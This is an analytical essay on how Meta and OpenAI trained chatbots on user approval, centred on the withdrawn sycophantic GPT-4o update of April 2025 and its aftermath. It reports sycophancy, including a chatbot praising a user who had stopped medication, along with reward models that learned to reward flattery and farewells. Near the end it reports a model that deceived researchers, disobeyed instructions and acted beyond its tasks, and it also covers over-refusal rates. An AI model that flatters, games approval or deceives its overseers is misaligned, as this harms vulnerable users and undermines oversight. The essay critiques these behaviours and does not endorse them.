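Users' reactions can be a misleading alternative to paid annotators' opinions because users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation closes, which Nie and colleagues call "ending bias". Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are farewells, and users like 10 of them but only 9 of the other 900. Users may be thanking the chatbot for help it gave five messages earlier, but the thumbs-up is attached to "You're so kind, sleep well!" A reward model trained on this data will predict that users are ten times as likely to like a farewell as any other response. Nie and colleagues see the same fault in the flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

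Another Meta team had already trained the company's general assistant, Meta AI, partly on the "love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a response (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one response in a thousand receives a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get one. They then trained three versions of the assistant, giving this prediction no weight, a small weight or a large weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested all three on real users.

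| Measure | No heart reward | Small weight | Large weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, relative to no heart reward | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The assistant became bubblier, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to say goodbye; in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version that weighted hearts more heavily sometimes replied to gibberish or a plain "ok" with one farewell after another.

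Training for approval therefore made this chatbot quicker to end conversations. People usually fear the opposite from training for engagement, and a reward based on whether the user sends another message would push the chatbot to keep conversations going.

Nie and colleagues found other problems with training on user reactions. People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even a necessary one, so a chatbot trained on these ratings would learn to give a long answer instead of asking. People also rate some kinds of chat more generously than others, so a reward model can predict ratings well by identifying the kind of chat without evaluating the response. It can also credit the latest message for satisfaction that came from an earlier one.

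Because of these faults and the failure of version 12, Meta used predicted reactions only as extra scores in rejection sampling, to help rank responses the chatbot had already written, and not directly as a reward in reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling will favour a slightly more flattering response among several ordinary ones, whereas reinforcement learning can keep changing the chatbot until it writes things it would never have written before.

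But the restriction may have had less effect than it seems. The chosen responses still became training examples. In a small study, Meta also found that predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chatting correlated closely with the scores of the annotator-based reward model, which it did use in reinforcement learning. If annotators enjoy flattery as much as users do, leaving out users' ratings will not remove the flattery.

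### What Meta did not report

The appendix to *CharacterFlywheel* gives mathematics scores for 13 versions of a chatbot built for social conversation, but no rate of safety violations for any of them. Its "instruction violations" are failures to play a character properly. Without a rate of safety violations, the fall in false refusals is difficult to interpret, because a chatbot that also refused fewer of the requests it should refuse could show the same fall.

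Han and colleagues did publish both rates. With a small weight on hearts, false refusals fell by 1.1 percentage points, but violations on prompts designed to provoke them rose by 1.4. A reader who saw only the false refusals would think the chatbot had improved. The reward model had learned to penalise even correct refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering such examples out of the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

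The increase in violations is small, and Han and colleagues give no margin of error for it. It also comes from a different product, so the AI characters may not have become less safe in the same way. But Meta clearly can check, since Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) reported on safety tests of another Meta product.

Nie and colleagues also report nothing about users' wellbeing, and conversation depth is a poor substitute because harmful conversations can be long. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people whose conversations with chatbots had fed delusions. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as it otherwise would have. Chatbots' misrepresentations of their own sentience also predicted longer conversations.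 These are correlations in an unusual group of users, and people already absorbed in a chat may be the ones who turn it romantic. Meta's depth measure would still count the extra messages as success. Romantic role-play was common enough on Meta's apps to have its own category in the company's analysis, and Meta's rules for it later became controversial.

Every lift in the table was measured over a single week. People may chat more with a character because its manner is new, and a week is too short to tell whether the interest lasts. Longer tests are practical, since Irvine and colleagues followed groups of at least 10,000 new Chai users for 30 days, although they too measured only whether people came back. Han and colleagues checked whether people were still using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after they started. A 10-point increase in the share of first-day responses that received a heart was associated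 with 8% higher odds of staying, but satisfied users probably give more hearts and stay longer whatever the chatbot does.

There are also no separate results for teenagers. According to 404 Media, Instagram was blocking minors from AI Studio, its platform for making and using these characters, by about the time the published tests ended. Meta later offered teenagers a limited set of characters on subjects such as sport and education, then announced in January 2026 that it would suspend their access to all AI characters worldwide. In an update to Mosseri and Wang (2025), *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, the company said it was building a new version with parental controls.

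Meta has gained another commercial reason to want people to chat. Since 16 December 2025, Instagram's privacy policy has allowed the company to use conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements, as Naidu (2025) explained in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. A longer conversation can now help Meta sell advertising elsewhere in its apps, even if the chat contains no ads.

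## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Outsiders know more than usual about how this happened. OpenAI published two explanations, and seven months later *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gave a fuller account in The New York Times, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

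### How return rates became a yardstick

OpenAI began as a research laboratory, and its researchers did not at first care how often people used its products. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track ChatGPT use by the hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial because some colleagues asked why it would matter "if people use the thing or not". By April 2025 the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important metric.

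According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), ChatGPT asked people millions of times a day to choose between two responses. OpenAI turned their choices into a training signal that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. One person who worked on the model described the effect on daily active users as a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

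OpenAI was fairly open about choosing versions this way. In an August 2024 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, the company announced an update that users "tend to prefer", according to its experiments and feedback, and admitted that it could not say exactly how the responses differed.

### From the candidates to the rollback

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and A/B tested them with some users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

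HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

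OpenAI started releasing HH anyway on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". In its release notes, OpenAI said the changes in manner were subtle and made the model "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". This may be a more favourable description of the eagerness that Model Behavior had objected to.

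Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Others posted more worrying responses. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former technology officials at American regulators, cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT told this person it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These examples show how bad the responses could get, but they don't establish how common such responses were.

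By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Altman wrote that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day (Neowin, *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025). By then 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

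### How the training produced flattery

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out that Tuesday and attributed the problem to a focus on "short-term feedback". In a longer post on 2 May, the company wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

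OpenAI has not published the weights it gave these signals. An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect even if nobody touches the old one. Suppose the model writes two replies to the person with the cereal café, one frank and one flattering. If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, a reply's total score is:

total = (1 − w) × primary score + w × thumbs score

| Invented scores | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
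|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs signal | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Total with w = 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Total with w = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The flattering reply scores higher once w exceeds one third. A small increase in the weight, from 0.3 to 0.4, therefore changes which reply the training encourages in every conversation with a similar pattern of scores.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams that investigated were more definite and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Joanne Jang, who led Model Behavior, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used that feedback. Other factors may have contributed. According to Georgetown Law, Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, said the update had launched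 with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs data in this way for the first time after collecting it for years. The signal was probably less new than the longer post suggests. In its first post, OpenAI said it normally uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to teach its models. It had also used the side-by-side comparisons well before April. The update therefore gave users' approval more influence over a model that had already learned from it. Thumbs data also have faults, such as the surplus of thumbs-ups that Meta found at the ends of conversations.

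### What OpenAI knew before the launch

Most of OpenAI's evidence about the update was favourable. The model generally did well on fixed test questions, including those about behaviour, and A/B tests suggested that people liked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause harm. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave, already prohibited it. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that it released the update because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call".

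The A/B tests offered limited reassurance because they measured users' approval, which the training had also rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well in the tests. Only a check that did not depend on users' approval could have exposed the problem. OpenAI had no sycophancy test, even though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. It also overruled its testers, which Willison considered the biggest mistake.

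In OpenAI's defence, a company that cancelled a release whenever someone felt uneasy would release very little. How much the testers' objection should have counted depends on how specific it was, and the accounts differ on that. According to OpenAI's post, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The employees say a team had identified excessive validation and was discussing it as sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. But if the employees are right, the people who approved the launch had a much clearer warning available than "slightly off".

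The accounts also differ in the test results they report. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but when it explains the decision it mentions only that users liked the model. The four employees add that HH brought people back more often. This is compatible with OpenAI's account, since daily return is a usage pattern. But someone who read only OpenAI's post would conclude that the company had misjudged user satisfaction, and would not learn that HH had also raised a growth metric. Neither account gives the size of the increase or explains how much it counted in the decision.

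### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the version it had released on 27 March. OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses", and it presumably was more balanced than HH. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. In March, weeks before HH came out, Altman had also begun receiving strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

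OpenAI could have gone back further, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it kept GG because it did not want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Willison noted when GG came out that it had also reached second place on LM Arena, but visitors to that site vote for the answers they like, so we can't tell from the ranking whether GG's answers were better or just more pleasing. OpenAI already knew about the problem when it made this trade-off between abilities and tone, and hundreds of millions of people used the resulting model.

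OpenAI adjusted the system prompt of the model it kept. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, OpenAI concedes that system prompts affect responses less than further training does. It also reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. The release notes record only one change to GPT-4o after the rollback, an instruction about making images, so the version tested was probably the one the rollback restored, or something close to it. OpenAI has published no score for the withdrawn update, so it is impossible to say how much of the flattery the rollback removed.

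### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its 2 May post, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Of OpenAI's promises, the one to test for sycophancy has the best evidence behind it. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In early A/B tests, it found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The April A/B tests had tracked users' ratings, preferences and usage but had no adequate measure of sycophancy. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance on the chatbot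 was not yet part of its release process. It added tests for this in October, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Mental health was still among the safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, published in 2026.

These figures warrant caution because OpenAI produced them itself, and Georgetown Law found no independent verification when it reviewed the company's fixes in July 2025. A model trained to lower its sycophancy score may also learn to flatter in ways the scoring misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that subtler flattery is a large improvement in the short term but argues that it could be more dangerous later, because people would not notice it.

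It is harder to tell whether problems with a model's behaviour now block launches, because OpenAI's release notes list only what the company released. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, after less than a week because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. That version had already passed whatever checks came before release. In March 2026 the company reduced "teaser-style" phrases in ChatGPT's responses, such as "You'll never believe…", which had also already reached users.

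The little evidence available on hands-on testing is discouraging. Schechner and colleagues report that in December 2025 OpenAI executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it, though they don't report that flattery was one of the employees' concerns. OpenAI said it had changed its training so that user feedback would not carry too much weight. But also in December 2025, as the company came under pressure to grow, Altman told staff to make "better use of user signals".

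OpenAI kept the promise about communication for some releases. It listed known limitations when it updated ChatGPT's voice feature in June 2025, but its release notes give none for the changes to ChatGPT's default tone in January, February and March 2026. On 10 January 2026 it cut how long one model spent thinking because users preferred faster responses, but the release notes mention this only in an entry dated 4 February. The company has become more forthcoming about serious misbehaviour. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new framework for reporting them.

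### Measurement error or commercial choice

OpenAI presents the episode as a failure of measurement, and considerable evidence supports that. The company had no test for sycophancy, its own rules discouraged it, and it withdrew the update within days even though the update had done well on the share of users returning daily. A company that put that measure above everything else would have kept the update. I would not put much weight on the withdrawal, though, because by then the flattery was embarrassing OpenAI in public, which gave it commercial reasons to stop.

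The case for a commercial choice rests on how OpenAI made the decision. It had tracked return rates for two years but still had no sycophancy test, although it said it had discussed the risk "for a while". Staff had warned about training on user signals. When the figures conflicted with the judgement of the specialists in tone, OpenAI followed the figures. This counts as a choice about priorities even if nobody wanted a sycophantic chatbot.

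Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), from June 2026, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o "to maximize engagement" and cites the company's admission that the model had become overly supportive. In that admission, OpenAI blamed short-term feedback and did not mention engagement, so the admission supports the allegation less than the complaint implies. Eight states that sued in October 2026 allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it focuses on product safety and has built protections that many competitors lack.

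The evidence so far supports a position between OpenAI's and the plaintiffs'. OpenAI probably did not know how sycophantic HH was, and nothing its employees told reporters shows that anyone expected serious harm and released it regardless. But OpenAI was partly responsible for not knowing, and despite its doubts it chose the version that people came back to. It is still unclear how much daily return counted in that decision, compared with users' stated preferences. Georgetown's reviewers asked in 2025 who had approved the launch and what the company knew about the risk beforehand. State investigators may now be able to find out, because in June 2026 a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged, as eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported.

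## ChatGPT after the rollback: a less flattering model and a growth target

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 remained ChatGPT's default until August. OpenAI then replaced it with GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter people less. Some users disliked the change. ChatGPT's growth also slowed, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff to raise the number of daily users. Several other things changed in the same months, so the timing alone doesn't show that OpenAI lost users because its chatbot was franker, or that the company retreated in response.

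### How users received GPT-5

OpenAI called GPT-5 "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and reported that it gave poor responses in mental-health emergencies over 25% less often. Outside testers agreed that it was safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found clear improvements, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

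Many users found the new model cold and were angry that OpenAI had removed the old one. One told Sam Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend". Within days Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He said OpenAI would consider its usage in deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). He also admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, Fortune).

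These complaints are poor evidence of what most users wanted. The users who loudly objected to flattery in April may well have been different people from those who missed it in August. Someone who regards a chatbot as a friend also has more reason to write to the company that makes it than someone who uses it to tidy up emails.

### How many users showed signs of distress

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such distress was. The table adds the number of people each share would represent among 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's audience at the time. The last column shows how much less often clinicians found fault with the updated GPT-5 than with GPT-4o in difficult conversations.

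| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 42% |

The groups overlap, so adding them together overstates the number of people affected. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* gives a figure of about three million people a week, which is the sum of the three rows.

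OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change these estimates a great deal, because the conversations are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector catches four in five of them, or 0.04% of all users, and wrongly flags another 0.03%, the estimate will be 0.07%, and more than two in five of the people flagged will be false alarms. Mental-health professionals, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

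The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone ill. People with psychosis use popular products too, and OpenAI took its sample after GPT-5 came out, so there is no comparable figure for the months when GPT-4o was the default. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Those cases make it plausible that ChatGPT caused harm, but they don't show how common it was.

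In OpenAI's tests, the version of GPT-5 that people called cold in August often fell short of the company's own guidelines, which complicates the idea that users were rejecting a safe model. On more than 1,000 mental health conversations deliberately chosen to be hard, it followed the guidelines 27% of the time, compared with 92% for the October version. On emotional reliance, the score rose from 50% to 97%. The October version had an advantage, because OpenAI used the same detailed guidelines to teach the model and to grade it.

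### Code Orange

That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", an internal alarm used to focus staff on one urgent problem. OpenAI had declared one over sycophancy in the spring, according to Schechner and colleagues, but this one was about growth. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees who could see the company's Slack messages described this to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

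The reporters also paraphrase Turley as saying that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. This is the closest thing on record to an OpenAI executive linking a less validating chatbot to weak growth. But the word "safer" may be the reporters' rather than Turley's, and a model can also fail to connect with users because it is dull, slow or no more capable than the previous one.

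Turley faced real competition from Google, which had released a popular image generator, Nano Banana, in August. Google's Gemini app had then briefly displaced ChatGPT at the top of the app store. The 5% target was modest compared with the 40% growth in ChatGPT's weekly users between the end of March and early August. Aiming for 5% in under three months suggests either that growth in daily use had slowed sharply or that OpenAI wanted 5% on top of the growth it already expected.

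In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. Users could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". A good argument for offering this choice is that people differ in how they like to be spoken to, and someone who picks "friendly" knows what they have picked, whereas the April update flattered everyone by default. But the people whom constant validation harms may be among the most eager to choose it.

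OpenAI then responded to complaints about GPT-5 by making its successors, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, warmer. By then, it had added emotional reliance to the tests it runs before each release. This was better than its approach in April, when it had no test for the fault its update introduced, but the company still judges its own results.

### Code red and user signals

In early December, Altman declared a "code red", two weeks after Google released a model that beat OpenAI's best on several measures. He told staff to pause side projects, including the Sora video generator, for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before, whenever it wanted everyone to focus on one thing.

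The memo included an instruction to make "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues interpreted this as a call for more training on users' one-click feedback. They are probably right, although the words they quote from the memo don't mention training. Altman's example of success was reaching the top of LM Arena, the public voting site where GPT-4o had done well after training on users' choices. One person involved said a developer can train a model to share users' preferences and then "max out the score".

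According to the Journal, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this method and could now benefit from it. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations and sometimes mirror a person's tone. Some doctors and victims' advocates suspect that this feature worsened some users' mental-health problems. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". It is unclear how far engineers then changed the training. An instruction to use feedback better could mean giving it more weight or filtering out the thumbs-ups that reward flattery.

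### ChatGPT's tone in 2026

After that, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default tone warmer in some updates and more restrained in others. On 22 January 2026 it rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version of the model, to make it more conversational. An update on 10 February made responses "more measured and grounded". In March, GPT-5.3 Instant brought fewer caveats and fewer "unnecessary dead ends", which OpenAI attributed directly to user feedback. Two weeks later, the company reduced the teaser phrases that invite another message. In May it made everyday conversation more natural and shortened overlong answers.

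The removal of the teasers suggests that OpenAI had goals besides prolonging conversations. Its written rules had also moved away from flattery and dependence. In October 2025, it added a section to the Model Spec that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. But the release notes include no sycophancy scores for the 2026 updates, so outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT became more flattering as it became more conversational.

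The reduction in caveats is ambiguous in the same way. In January OpenAI said it was working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses". Users do complain about these faults, but the release notes include no refusal rates that would show whether OpenAI was correcting them or loosening its rules.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

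Only paying subscribers could use GPT-4o, and they had to select it in place of the default. If OpenAI counted free users in the total, the 0.1% figure understates the model's popularity among people with access to it. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated that 0.1% might be about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of its weekly users, the number would be closer to 900,000.

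Some of these users protested. When Altman appeared on a live podcast that month, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman did not address the retirement directly, but said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". Other users tried to build copies of the model on their own computers, using the version that OpenAI still sold to developers.

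OpenAI gave up some devoted customers by retiring GPT-4o, which counts against the view that it would do anything to keep users hooked. But the retirement is not strong evidence that OpenAI acted for safety reasons. In its announcement, the company did not give sycophancy or users' mental health as a reason, even though families were suing it over GPT-4o. It cited low use and a wish to concentrate on newer models, and Altman had said in August that usage would be a factor in the decision. Retiring a model with few users also saved OpenAI the work of maintaining it.

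### Did the colder tone slow ChatGPT's growth?

The public counts of weekly users are enough for a rough check.

| Date | Weekly users of ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 500 million |
| Early August 2025, just before GPT-5 | 700 million |
| February 2026 | 910 million |
| End of August 2026 | More than 1 billion |
| 21 October 2026 | More than 1.2 billion |

Turley gave the first two figures in a post quoted by Willison (2025). They imply growth of about 8% a month before GPT-5. Growth was about 4% a month from August to February, and OpenAI missed its goal of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Information dates the slowdown to GPT-5's release and notes that users complained about a colder personality and a smaller jump in ability than they had expected. Google was also improving quickly. ChatGPT already had 700 million users, which left fewer people to win over, so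 growth might have slowed whatever OpenAI released.

OpenAI's leaders told investors in February 2026 that growth had picked up again, and credited the warmer tone of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and their better performance on workplace tasks. Business Today, relaying a CNBC report, put the new rate at more than 10% a month. If that referred to weekly users, it did not last. ChatGPT grew from 910 million users to a little over 1 billion by August, or less than 2% a month. At 10% a month, it would have reached 1.6 billion. The warmer personality, which ChatGPT kept throughout this period, may have helped, but it didn't restore the growth of early 2025.

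The problems that surfaced that spring had little to do with tone. OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets after Anthropic gained ground in coding and among businesses, and it was struggling to keep subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Growth accelerated in the autumn, after OpenAI launched its more capable GPT-6 models in September. This fits the theory that a model's ability matters more than its manner, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, just as it didn't in the earlier case.

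OpenAI could probably measure how ChatGPT's tone affects how often people return. The January system-prompt update changed the chatbot's personality but not the underlying model, so an A/B test of the update would isolate the effect of tone. The company has not published such a result. GPT-5's colder manner may have driven some users away, but public evidence doesn't show how many, and weak gains in ability explain the slowdown at least as well.

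OpenAI's goals also changed. In February it told investors to expect 2.75 billion weekly users by 2030. But it was also planning to shift its attention to coding tools and business customers at the expense of consumers, according to Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*.

### Testing what companies say they aim for

In August 2025, three days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI wrote that its goal was not to hold people's attention and that less time in the product was often "a sign it worked". The 5% growth target came two months later. It doesn't strictly contradict the earlier statement, because OpenAI had rejected time spent as its measure of success, not return visits. But setting a target for return visits goes further than tracking them, because staff can also meet it by making the product harder to give up.

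OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". The phrase is vague, but the company's guidelines on emotional reliance try to define the opposite, which they describe as exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. OpenAI tests new models against these guidelines. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She had raised concerns as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. The two companies later stopped working together. Her account shows that OpenAI's staff knew of the danger, but not that they expected the specific failures of 2025.

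Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want people to keep returning to ChatGPT. The company announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid tiers, and Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reported that the first advertisers each had to commit at least $200,000. The ads started in February. Altman's code red had delayed them, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’*. In delaying them, OpenAI put ChatGPT's quality and popularity ahead of immediate advertising income.

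OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that by the end of August ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. By 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform, and OpenAI was extending it to 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is about $1 for each of a billion weekly users. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, as much as 240 of those users, so for now OpenAI has far more to gain from keeping subscribers than from showing free users a few more ads.

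The ads may also encourage OpenAI to attract shopping questions rather than long conversations and, in the worst case, to tilt the answers. OpenAI sells advertisers access to people who are comparing products and deciding what to buy, so a lonely person who talks to ChatGPT all evening is probably worth less to a software company than someone who asks one question about accounting packages. Anthropic gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping, arguing that an assistant that carries ads has to consider whether the conversation offers a chance to sell something. Anthropic mocked ads in chatbots in a Super Bowl campaign, which Altman called "clearly dishonest", PPC Land reported. He said OpenAI would never run ads the way the campaign showed.

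Anthropic deserves the same scrutiny. It has promised to keep Claude free of ads, and it says that being genuinely helpful is a core principle of Claude's constitution, the document that guides how it trains the model. A written principle is weak evidence of how any company will behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the April update went out. Anthropic's promise about ads is easier to check, because anyone can see whether Claude shows them. So far, keeping it costs the company little, because Anthropic earns its money through business contracts and subscriptions. The promise is also useful in marketing against a rival that needs to pay for a huge free audience. Anthropic has left itself room to change its mind, saying only that it would be open about its reasons.

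Anthropic's claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" goes too far. Anthropic sells subscriptions, and people are less likely to cancel if they enjoy the chatbot, whether for its accuracy or its compliments. No leak comparable to the Code Orange memo has shown how Anthropic uses retention figures. That may be because Anthropic behaves better, or because The New York Times has not interviewed dozens of its employees. Of the three companies, Meta was the most candid, since its engineers wrote that their characters were meant to be engaging and then trained them to be.

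### The launch OpenAI cancelled

The best evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. In internal tests, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had also postponed its planned erotic mode indefinitely in March, partly for safety reasons, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer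 gambles* (The Daily Perspective, 2026).

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra set OpenAI back in a close race, and it shows that tests of a model's behaviour can now stop a launch there. But the decision was easier than the one OpenAI faced in April 2025. Business customers don't want software that deceives them or opens applications without permission, so cancelling the model served both safety and sales, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra, launched only weeks earlier. Flattery is a harder test because users like it. OpenAI has said it would now block a flattering model even if it did well in A/B tests, but it has not disclosed a case of doing so.

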